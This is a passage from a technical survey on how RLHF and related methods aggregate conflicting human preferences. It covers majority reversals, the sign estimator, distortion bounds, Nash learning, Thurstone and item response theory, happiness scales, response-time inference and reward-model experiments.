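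The curve of the logistic function causes this ambiguity. If the chance of choosing A were a linear function of the gap, such as ½ + gap/10, the average chance would equal the chance at the average gap. The 70–30 population would choose A 48% of the time, and the majority would correctly favor B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, mention an older voting model with this linearity, in which people vote for an option with a probability equal to its utility. Counting the votes then reveals the option with the highest total utility.

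Several comparisons by the same rater can reveal more. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, have each rater compare the same pair of models on the same task d times. If A wins W of these comparisons, and β is 1, they estimate the rater's gap as

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0

and then average the estimates over raters. If p is the rater's chance of choosing A, the estimate is on average equal to the first d terms of a series for the log odds:

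(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …, where q = 1 − p

With one comparison per rater, only p − q remains, so averaging over raters just counts votes. In the 70–30 example, the average estimate is then 0.05, which has the wrong sign. It stays positive up to seven comparisons per rater, becomes negative at eight, and approaches the true value of −0.2 with more comparisons.

Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of repetitions needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Few datasets have enough repetition, however. They cite a public chatbot ranking with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user. The method also requires independent answers, so a rater who remembers the first choice and repeats it adds no information.

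According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, asking each rater to compare two different pairs is enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population under some structural conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to output a distribution of utilities for each response, which can reveal disagreement that a single score would hide.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues recover the order of average utilities from single comparisons by assuming that disagreement is symmetric. Write each rater's gap as t + e, where t is the average gap and e is the rater's deviation from it. Then

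P(A over B) = average over raters of σ(t + e)

Suppose that a deviation of e from t is always as common as one of −e. If t is zero, each such pair of raters contributes σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, so the average is one half. Increasing t raises every term. A therefore wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when t is positive, however large the disagreement is. The raters with gaps of 6 and −2 meet this condition because they deviate by 4 in opposite directions, and A wins more than half of their comparisons.

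The condition has to hold for the difference between two responses, but the paper states it for each response separately, which isn't quite enough. Suppose that three equally large groups deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 for response A, and by 0, 1 and −1 for response B. Each set of deviations is symmetric, but the differences between A and B are −1, −1 and 2, which are not. The normal distributions that economists commonly use for varied tastes satisfy the stronger condition.

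Symmetry ensures the majorities are correct, but the ordinary fit can still go wrong by combining them into a Borda count. Suppose half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of −1, while the others give accuracy 0 and length 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. The second group's choices are less certain, so the fit gives them more weight, and the learned reward favours longer answers. If the feature differences are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, length gets about a fifth as much weight as accuracy.

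The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of errors. It picks the rewards that rank the chosen response first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how far apart the two rewards are. If 56% of raters choose A over B, ranking A first contradicts 44% of the labels and ranking B first contradicts 56%. Under symmetry, the order of average utilities agrees with every majority, so no other order contradicts fewer labels. The sign estimator also corrects the error in the example where 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, because the majority there is right about every pair.

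The sign estimator fails when disagreement is skewed so that the majority prefers the option that is worse on average. In the 70–30 example, the average gap (A minus B) is −0.2, and 70% of raters deviate from it by +1.2 and 30% by −2.8. A wins the majority, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the ordinary fit does. A developer can't detect this skew from single anonymous comparisons.

In general, the sign estimator also recovers only the order of the options, not the strength of preferences between them. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, however, it can recover the relative weights. Only the overall scale is then unknown, and the developer can adjust λ to compensate. Minimizing the exact number of errors is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation, which has the same form as the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues use against label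 flips. The error bound for the sign estimator shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. In simulations, the method did better than the ordinary fit even though the simulated raters did not satisfy the symmetry condition.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Even if no method can always find the best response, we can still measure how bad the result can be. Gölz and colleagues do this with distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users get half the average utility they could have had. A method's guarantee is its distortion for the worst possible population, given unlimited comparisons. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and all raters share the same β, which is therefore the log odds of choosing a response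 worth 1 over one worth 0.

With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β / (4σ(β) − 2)

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If raters choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, β is 4.60 and the bound is 2.34. It is 1.08 for a β of 1 and 5.00 for a β of 10. More consistent raters make the guarantee worse, because their choices show less about how strong their preferences are.

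An example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose β is 4.60 and there are many answers, one of them special. A minority of 2.3% of raters value the special answer at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining raters value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority choose the special answer 99% of the time and the rest choose it 48.9% of the time, so the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. All other pairs are also tied. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0229, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't reveal this difference. A method can therefore only guess which answer is special, and with many answers it will almost always guess wrong.

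RLHF has worse guarantees than this minimum. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on moving from the starting model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least β/(4σ(β) − 2) | At least the same |
| Nash learning | Exactly β/(4σ(β) − 2) | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | Grows at least in proportion to β, and at most with its square | Grows at least exponentially with β; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

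For a β of 4.60 and no limit, the guarantee for RLHF lies somewhere between 2.34 and 5.50.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train a preference model that compares two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, so no single score has to summarise a response. Two language models then play a game that each wins by producing the preferred response. The goal of training is the game's Nash equilibrium, a model whose responses win at least half of the time against those of any other model. If one response beats all the others, and nothing limits training, the equilibrium always produces it. If majorities form a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the equilibrium mixes the responses. In one of the paper's examples, three groups that each have a preference about only one pair of answers together form such a circle.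 If one group makes up 32.3% of the population and the other two 33.8% each, the equilibrium produces the three answers with those same probabilities. A reward model would favour a single answer, and a slight change in group sizes could make it favour another.

The guarantee for Nash learning has a short proof. For utilities between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

P(A over B) − ½ ≤ (β/4) × u(A) − (σ(β) − ½) × u(B)

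Let A come from the equilibrium model and B from the permitted model with the highest average utility. The equilibrium model wins at least half of the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side must therefore also be at least zero on average, and rearranging it gives the bound. The proof works for any limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, as long as the same limit applies to both models.

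RLHF does much worse with a limit because the rewards of two responses can depend mostly on how often they beat a third that the model can't produce. Suppose β is 10, and 99.9% of raters value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The other 0.1% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A's average value is about 100 times B's, and A wins 73% of comparisons between the two. Against C, however, B wins 0.10% of the time and A only 0.06%. If C appears in the data 2,000 times as often as A or B, these rare wins decide the Borda count, and B gets a higher reward than A. Suppose also that the starting model produces A and B equally often and C almost never, and that the limit allows it to shift between A and B but not to reach C. RLHF then moves the model to B, whereas Nash learning moves it to A.

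The example depends on raters comparing responses that differ greatly from those the model produces. Developers often have raters compare the starting model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential lower bound for that case and leave the exact distortion as an open question. A worst-case guarantee is also weak evidence of typical performance. With two responses and no limit, Nash learning produces whatever the majority prefers, so it doesn't correct the reversal in the 70–30 example.

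Giving people different answers can avoid part of the loss. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) imagine two equally common types of user who prefer different responses. Each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. A model that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of ½, while a model that knows each user's type achieves 1. Their method extends the optimal guarantee to every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The distortion approaches 1 for groups whose members share a favourite response. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

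### Is average utility the right target?

In all these results, a method errs if it fails to maximise average utility, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports that standard. Suppose that each person's choices between gambles are consistent enough to be represented by a utility, and that society's are too. Suppose also that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Society must then rank options by the sum of individual utilities, which gives the same order as the average. Aouad and colleagues use this argument, but they point out that the utilities in their model concern outcomes that are certain, whereas Harsanyi's concern gambles.

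Shirali and colleagues offer a more technical defence of averaging utilities. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's utility, so a sensible target shouldn't depend on it. Suppose A is worth 3 to one person and 1 to another, while B is worth 2 and 2.5. If options are ranked by the utility of whoever is worse off, B wins, with a minimum of 2 against 1. Adding 5 to the second person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, but now A wins, with a minimum of 3 against 2. Ranking options by the product of the two utilities has the same problem. The average favours B both before and after the change. Under some technical conditions, they proved that only a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, doesn't depend on the zero points, and equal weights are the natural choice.

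The average depends on the units chosen for each person's utilities, since doubling one person's utilities doubles that person's influence. Choices can't distinguish stronger preferences from a higher β, so the models above assume the same β for everyone. If two raters have equally strong preferences but one reads more carefully and has twice the β, a method that infers gaps from repeated choices will give the careful rater's preferences twice the weight. Another convention is to put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but this treats a person who barely cares about any of the responses like one whose health depends on them.

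People can also reject the average on moral grounds. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. The choice is harder when a minority has intense preferences. If 1% of users gain 200 from a response and everyone else loses 1, its average benefit is about 1. That seems a good reason to mention a drug interaction that endangers a few patients, but a worse reason to include propaganda that a few users are fanatical about, even though the numbers could be identical. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" when people's preferences differ.

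A target that responds to intensity also gives raters a reason to exaggerate it. A rater who can state any number might write 1,000, whereas a binary label limits one rater's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can still manipulate the result with binary labels. In the example where 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, B wins with a Borda count of 70% to A's 60%. If slightly more than a third of the majority falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls below 60% and A wins. The false labels help the response with the higher average utility in this example, but the tactic works whatever the utilities are.

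Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. An and Du (2026) cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*: with three or more possible winners, every deterministic voting rule can be manipulated unless one voter always decides. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore also considers a weaker standard, under which no labeler can gain more than a small amount by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the Median-of-MLEs, which approximately meets this standard by fitting a model to each labeler and taking the median. One labeler's exaggeration can move the median only slightly, but the median also gives no extra weight to honest reports of a large loss. In the 70–30 example, the median gap is 1 whether the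 minority loses 3 or 1,000.

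## Evidence from psychometrics and experimental economics

Psychologists and economists were inferring hidden quantities from coarse answers long before RLHF. They faced the same problems of unequal noise, differing thresholds and unknown scales, and they have tested some remedies on people.

### Thurstone's cases

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment turns the rate at which observers choose A over B into a distance between the two:

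distance = z × √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the choice rate (0.67 for 75%), s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two perceptions, and r is the correlation between them. Thurstone distinguished five cases.

| Case | Assumption | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges each pair many times | Full formula |
| II | Many observers judge each pair once | Full formula |
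| III | Perceptions are uncorrelated | z × √(s_A² + s_B²) |
| IV | Uncorrelated, with nearly equal spreads | z × (s_A + s_B)/√2 |
| V | Uncorrelated, with equal spreads | z × √2 × s |

Choice rates alone can't determine every term in the full formula, because each pair of specimens supplies one choice rate but adds one unknown correlation, and the spreads and positions are unknown too. Case III has few enough unknowns to be solved with four or more specimens. Case V uses the common standard deviation s as the unit of the scale.

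That unit depends on the observers. Suppose two specimens of handwriting differ by 1 in excellence. Observers whose perceptions have a standard deviation of 1 choose the better specimen 76% of the time, while observers with a standard deviation of 2 choose it 64% of the time. Case V therefore puts the same specimens 1 unit apart for the first group and half a unit apart for the second.

Correlation between perceptions also matters. If the specimens are so similar that perceptions of them have a correlation of 0.9, the first group chooses the better one 98.7% of the time, and Case V puts them 3.2 units apart instead of 1. The typo fix in the earlier example got its large reward gap the same way.

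### Examiners with different standards

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests, allows every question to have its own threshold and its own noise. In its two-parameter form,

P(correct answer) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is a person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the answers respond to ability. The same formula can describe examiners who pass or fail essays. Then θ is the quality of the essay, b is the examiner's pass mark and a is the examiner's sensitivity.

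| Examiner | Pass mark b | Sensitivity a | Passes a weak essay (θ = −1) | Passes a strong essay (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 12% | 50% |
| Inattentive | 0 | 0.2 | 45% | 55% |

If the lenient examiner marked only weak essays and the strict one only strong essays, both would pass half of them, and the results would not show that the essays differed in quality. To reveal the difference, the examiners have to mark some of the same essays. If both mark both kinds, each examiner's log odds of passing an essay are 2 higher for strong essays than for weak ones, which is the true gap in quality. An analyst who pooled their decisions and ignored the difference in their pass marks would get pass rates of 31% for weak essays and 69% for strong ones, a log-odds gap of only 1.6.

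For the inattentive examiner, the log odds differ by just 0.4. The Rasch model is a simpler version of the theory that gives every question or examiner the same sensitivity, so using it here would wrongly imply a smaller difference in quality. Estimating a separate sensitivity for each examiner corrects the error, but the unit is still arbitrary and the logistic curve still an assumption, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

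### Cutting a scale in two

Researchers who do have continuous scores sometimes throw the detail away, for example by dividing people into "anxious" and "not anxious" at the median. If the score is normally distributed and has a linear relationship with some outcome, the cut multiplies their correlation by

height of the normal curve at the cut / √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of people above the cut.

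| Share above the cut | Correlation multiplied by | A correlation of 0.50 becomes | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.37 | 54% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.29 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 7% |

When the relationship is weak, splitting the predictor at its median loses about as much precision as discarding 36% of the participants. Splitting the outcome at its median too would lower a correlation of 0.50 to 0.33.

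Splitting scores into two groups can also make a variable appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose exam results depend only on reading skill, and vocabulary has a correlation of 0.5 with reading skill but no effect of its own. A researcher splits both measures at their medians. Among the good readers, those with a large vocabulary have an average reading skill 0.90 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.60 for those with a small vocabulary. The large-vocabulary group therefore gets better exam results, and vocabulary appears to help. With the original reading scores, the researcher could have compared people of equal skill and found no effect.

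### Which group is happier?

Happiness surveys often offer three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined when researchers can tell from these answers which of two groups is happier on average. They concluded that this is unlikely ever to be possible without assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

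Suppose happiness, h, is normally distributed in two groups. Group 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and group 2 has mean −0.2 and standard deviation 1.5. People answer "very happy" if h is above 1 and "not too happy" if it is below −1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 16% | 30% |
| Pretty happy | 68% | 49% |
| Very happy | 16% | 21% |
| Mean of h | 0 | −0.2 |
| Mean of exp(h) | 1.65 | 2.52 |

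Group 1 is happier if h is the right scale. But the answers show only which side of each boundary a person is on, so they fit equally well if true happiness is exp(h) and the boundaries are 0.37 and 2.72. Group 2 is happier on that scale, because the exponential stretches the top, where group 2 has more people.

According to Bond and Lang, standard statistical models can't determine which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups' variances are exactly equal. If the group with the higher estimated mean also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the order. A yes-or-no question provides even less information, because a single percentage per group can't show whether the spreads differ.

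In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang replicated nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness and the U-shaped relation between happiness and age. None followed from the answers without further assumptions. An earlier version of their paper reported that some conclusions depend on whether happiness is normally or log-normally distributed. One example is whether Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods, made people happier.

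How worrying this is depends on how much stretching a reversal needs. With a scale of exp(c × h), the order in the example reverses once c exceeds

2 × difference in means / difference in variances

which is 0.32. At that value, a small step in h counts 1.9 times as much at the "very happy" boundary as at the "not too happy" one, which is hard to rule out. If group 2's standard deviation were 1.05 instead of 1.5, c would have to exceed 3.9, and a step at the top would have to count about 2,450 times as much as one at the bottom. One can reasonably reject such a scale.

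Another reply is to compare medians. Stretching the scale changes everyone's score but keeps people in the same order, so it never changes which group has the higher median. However, a median doesn't reflect how unhappy the least happy people are. Other economists have instead used the time people take to answer as additional data.

### What fast and slow choices reveal

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) turned to response times in *Time Will Tell* because of the problem of skewed noise. They begin with the known result that choice rates reveal no preference if the noise can have any shape, and they show how skew can arise without anyone making a mistake.

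In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a ticket with a 1-in-20 chance of paying 20. A payment of m has a utility of m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The person takes the ticket only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. The ticket's expected utility minus that of the sure payment ranges from −0.83 to 2.31 and averages about 0.05, so the ticket is better on average even though the person chooses it less often. This result depends on scaling utility so that a payment of 1 has the same utility on every occasion. If a payment of 20 had the same utility on every occasion instead, the sure payment would be better on average.

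People tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. Psychologists found this pattern in tasks with correct answers, such as picking the larger of two numbers, and later studies found it in choices between colours, delayed payments and risky bets. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the response time for each choice depends only on the size of the difference perceived on that occasion, and that larger differences give faster choices. They do not need to know the exact relationship.

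Their main theorem then gives a condition under which A must have at least as high an average utility as B, whatever the shape of the noise. At every time t,

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t)

where p is the share of choices that A wins, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A's and B's wins that take no longer than t. In other words, at any cut-off time, A must have won at least as often as B among the choices made by then. Suppose two people each choose between A and B 100 times:

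| Choices made within | First person: A | First person: B | Second person: A | Second person: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| 10 seconds | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Both people chose A 60 times. If A also leads at all the times in between, the first person must prefer A on average. The second person chose B quickly and A slowly, so B's advantage may have been large whenever they chose it, and the theorem doesn't establish which option that person prefers on average.

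The proof works by translating times into utility differences. Let D again be A's perceived utility minus B's. A choice is fast when D is far from zero, so the condition means that for every positive number v, D is above v at least as often as it is below −v. The average of D equals the area between those two probabilities as v runs from zero upwards:

average of D = ∫ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv

If the bracket is never negative, neither is the average.

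The condition requires A to win at least half of all choices over a long enough time. Response times can therefore confirm a majority or cast doubt on it, but this theorem can never show that the less popular option is better. In the lottery example, the fastest choices all favour the ticket, so the theorem doesn't show that the sure payment is better, and it doesn't show that the ticket is better either.

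Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that symmetric noise always produces data that meet the condition. Standard drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary, also produce such data. If neither option meets the condition, either the noise is skewed or response times don't work as assumed. When majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the condition can hold for at most two of the three pairs, so it may identify the misleading one.

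Random variation in response times does little harm if it is unrelated to the options, but systematic differences are more serious. For instance, if people choose a familiar option on impulse, they will choose it quickly even when they only slightly prefer it.

### A response-time reply on happiness

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the approach to other questions, including the one raised by Bond and Lang. An analyst who knew exactly how response time depends on strength of feeling could recover the whole distribution of feelings from yes-or-no answers and their timing. If the analyst knows only that stronger feelings give faster answers, they can still draw any conclusion that holds however the scale of feeling is stretched.

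One such conclusion concerns whether an extra dollar adds less happiness the richer someone is. Economists often assume it does, but a survey could show this pattern merely because of how people report their happiness. The test compares poor, middle-income and rich groups with equally spaced incomes. If, at every level of happiness, the share of middle-income people above that level is at least the average of the shares for the poor and the rich, then average happiness rises no more from middle to rich than from poor to middle, whatever scale is used for happiness. A yes-or-no question measures these shares at only one level. Response times can be used to infer them at other levels, provided that response times depend on happiness in the same way in all three groups.

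Using data from an earlier online survey, Benkert and colleagues clearly rejected the hypothesis that the benefit of extra income increases, but could not reject the hypothesis that it decreases. These results don't prove that the benefit decreases, but Bond and Lang's stretching argument doesn't undermine them as long as the timing assumption holds.

Benkert and colleagues also tested their method on choices distorted by framing. They used response times under two frames, each pushing people towards a different option, to predict how many people truly preferred each one. When checked against choices under a neutral frame, the prediction was close and more accurate than those of the alternative methods. This application assumes that the two frames push an indifferent person equally hard.

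### Predicting new choices

Response times can also rank two options that a person has never compared. Suppose the person chooses snack X over snack Z 80% of the time and snack Y over Z 70% of the time. Both beat Z, so these majorities don't show whether X is better than Y. If the noise is symmetric, X's advantage over Z exceeds its average in half of all choices between them. Larger advantages produce faster choices, so these are the fastest 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of X's wins, and the slowest of them gives the response time for an average advantage. For Y, the corresponding share is 0.5/0.7 = 71.4%. If the two response times are 1.8 seconds for X and 2.5 seconds for Y, X has the larger average advantage over Z and should beat Y.

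If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can predict the choice rate itself. For example, if 79% of X's wins over Z took at most 2.5 seconds, X should beat Y in 0.8 × 0.79 = 63% of choices. Predicting this figure from choice rates alone would require assuming a specific noise curve, such as the logistic.

The response-time method in the published 2021 version of *Time Will Tell* correctly predicted 81% of new snack choices, according to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. They tested the method on two existing datasets in which people repeatedly chose between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices in the first dataset, where no standard method exceeded 60%, and 72% in the second, where none exceeded 59%. When they used the version that assumes the same noise for every pair, this advantage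 disappeared.

These results are good evidence that response times contain information about preference strength. They don't test the theorem about skewed noise, because Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani assumed symmetric noise to obtain a prediction for every pair. The researchers checked their predictions against further choices, which are subject to the same noise, rather than against a separate measure of utility. The method also needs repeated choices by the same person.

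### Choices and valuations with different noise

Another way to learn how much someone likes an option is to ask them to put a number on it. Since the 1970s, experiments have found that people's choices often conflict with the values they state. For example, many people choose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences, and others that one of the two methods is biased.

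*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same disagreement if choices and valuations have different amounts of noise. Suppose a lottery is worth $12 to someone who can have $14 for certain instead. If the noise in their choices is normal with a standard deviation of $4, they take the $14 in 69% of choices. If the noise in their valuations is also normal but has a standard deviation of $1, 98% of their valuations of the lottery are below $14.

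Skewed noise can put the two methods on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose that when choosing, the person perceives the lottery as worth $15 in 60% of cases and $7.50 in the other 40%, which still averages $12. They then take the $14 only 40% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that if the noise only has to average zero, stable preferences are compatible with any combination of the two percentages. If the noise is symmetric, each person's two percentages must be on the same side of 50%.

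Differences between people loosen the restriction again. The researchers worked out which combinations remain possible for a whole group and compared them with two sets of data on risky options. One contains 323 experiments from earlier studies. The other contains 424 experiments from two recent projects, in which the same people made choices and stated values, giving 68,448 pairs of answers.

| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Prediction for the two group percentages | Earlier experiments that reject it | Recent experiments that reject it |
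|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in choices and valuations | Equal | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise, and symmetric preferences unrelated to the noise | Same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise only | At most 50 points apart | 3% | 0% |

Most experiments that seemed to show unstable preferences are therefore compatible with stable ones, but this is weak evidence because the predictions in the lower rows allow such a wide range of results. Linking each person's choice to their own valuation gives a stricter test. Suppose the average person values a lottery at $30 and one person says $20. That low figure is probably partly noise, so the person's true value is likely to be above $20, and they should choose the lottery over a sure $20 more than half of the time. When people's own valuations were close to the sure amount and that amount was below the average valuation, 55% chose the safer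 option. If preferences were stable and the test's other assumptions held, fewer than 50% should have done so.

O'Donoghue and colleagues then assumed that preferences and noise were both normally distributed, and estimated the average preference separately from choices and from valuations. They sorted the recent experiments into 84 groups and found significant differences between the two averages in 77% or 82% of them, depending on the estimation method. But choices made people look more risk-averse in about half of the groups, and valuations did in the other half. People looked more risk-averse in their choices when they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, and in their valuations when the lottery had three outcomes.

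Choices also varied about twice as much as valuations, measured by standard deviation. If preferences were stable, the extra variation would have to be noise. In Shah and colleagues' online tasks, comparisons were the more accurate format, so the less noisy format may depend on the task.

The estimates also assume normality, but the valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean. A rejection could therefore mean that preferences changed between the two tasks or that the assumed noise was wrong. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting choices and valuations from the same people, because the percentages alone did not show most of these inconsistencies.

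## Training experiments and simulations

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out labels, meaning the share of new comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher reward. This measure can't detect a reversal, and it gives a lower score to a model that avoids one. In the Casper example, a reward model that wrongly puts A first matches 60% of new labels, while one that correctly puts B first matches 40%. Finding reversals requires a measure of utility that doesn't come from the same binary labels. Simulations include such a measure by construction, but experiments with human labels need a substitute, such as a person's choice between two whole models.

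### Mixed objectives and mixed tastes

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and is trained to maximise the probability of the observed choices under Thurstone's Case III, in which each option has its own standard deviation. The other, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values, so it can also represent skewed distributions.

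The spreads give a measure of how much the labels depend on something other than the response:

explained variance = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

A value of 1 means that the response alone determines its utility. Lower values mean that utility also depends on something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging or by what standard.

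The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the original data, a model could predict the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the mean-and-variance version, explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The corresponding figures for the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

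They also checked 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output. Each pair contained one safe and one unsafe response.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
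| Mean and variance | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious scoring | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious scoring | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring replaces the mean with the first percentile of the score distribution. Suppose an unsafe response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If both distributions are normal, their first percentiles are −2.5 and −0.2, so the safe response scores higher despite its lower mean. All of the improvement came from this step, since both new models preferred unsafe responses more often than the standard model did when scored by their means. With cautious scoring, the categorical model preferred 25 of the 187 unsafe responses, compared with 47 for the standard model.

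Cautious scoring works here because unsafe responses score well on one standard and badly on the other, but it also penalises any other response that divides people. In the college-admissions example, it would reject the answer about grants, despite that answer's higher average utility, because most users find it slightly unwelcome. The experiment also didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot.

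Aouad and colleagues could measure average utility directly because they simulated their raters. They chose 200 personas from a collection of "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people, each built from one person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted each persona with a utility function, a weighted sum of 2,880 features from an open language model. They treated the mean of the 200 functions as the true average utility and used binary choices drawn from the personas as training data.

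With 200,000 comparisons, the weights from the ordinary fit were 63° from the true average weights and those from the sign estimator were 41° away, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The ordinary fit put 11.6% of pairs in the wrong order, and the sign estimator 8.2%. If the pairs differed equally in every direction, these angles would put 35% and 23% of them in the wrong order. Much of the error in the weights must therefore involve combinations of features that hardly differ between real responses.

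Both methods did worse when the researchers increased the differences between personas. When they multiplied the variance of the personas' utility functions by 12, the ordinary fit put 18.2% of pairs in the wrong order and the sign estimator 11.2%. They also tried sorting raters into groups and fitting a reward model to each group. With two groups, this method beat the ordinary fit but not the sign estimator, and its performance declined with three or five groups.

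These wrongly ordered pairs are reversals in the strict sense, although some come from limited data rather than disagreement between raters. The raters are the weak point, because two personas' chances of choosing a response differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and real people may disagree more. The researchers also used the logistic formula to convert each persona's choice probabilities into utilities. This treats choice rates as a measure of each persona's preference strength, so the simulation can't test whether an obvious typo produces too large a gap between two responses.

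### Grades instead of binary labels

Some developers ask annotators how much better one response is than another, then discard most of that information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that Llama 3's annotators chose among four grades of preference, but its developers treated the top two alike and dropped comparisons that received either of the other two.

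Liu and colleagues instead convert each grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and train on

loss = −z × ln σ(gap) − (1 − z) × ln σ(−gap)

where z stands for the share of people who would prefer the first response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would agree. Finer grades make each label less noisy. If 80% of people prefer A, a binary label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, the label can be 1 in 60% of cases and ½ in the other 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

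To test this, the researchers simulated labels for about 80,000 comparisons. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to set the "true" preference share for each pair, then drew labels with different numbers of levels from that share. They trained two small language models as reward models, five times for each kind of label, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better.

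| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

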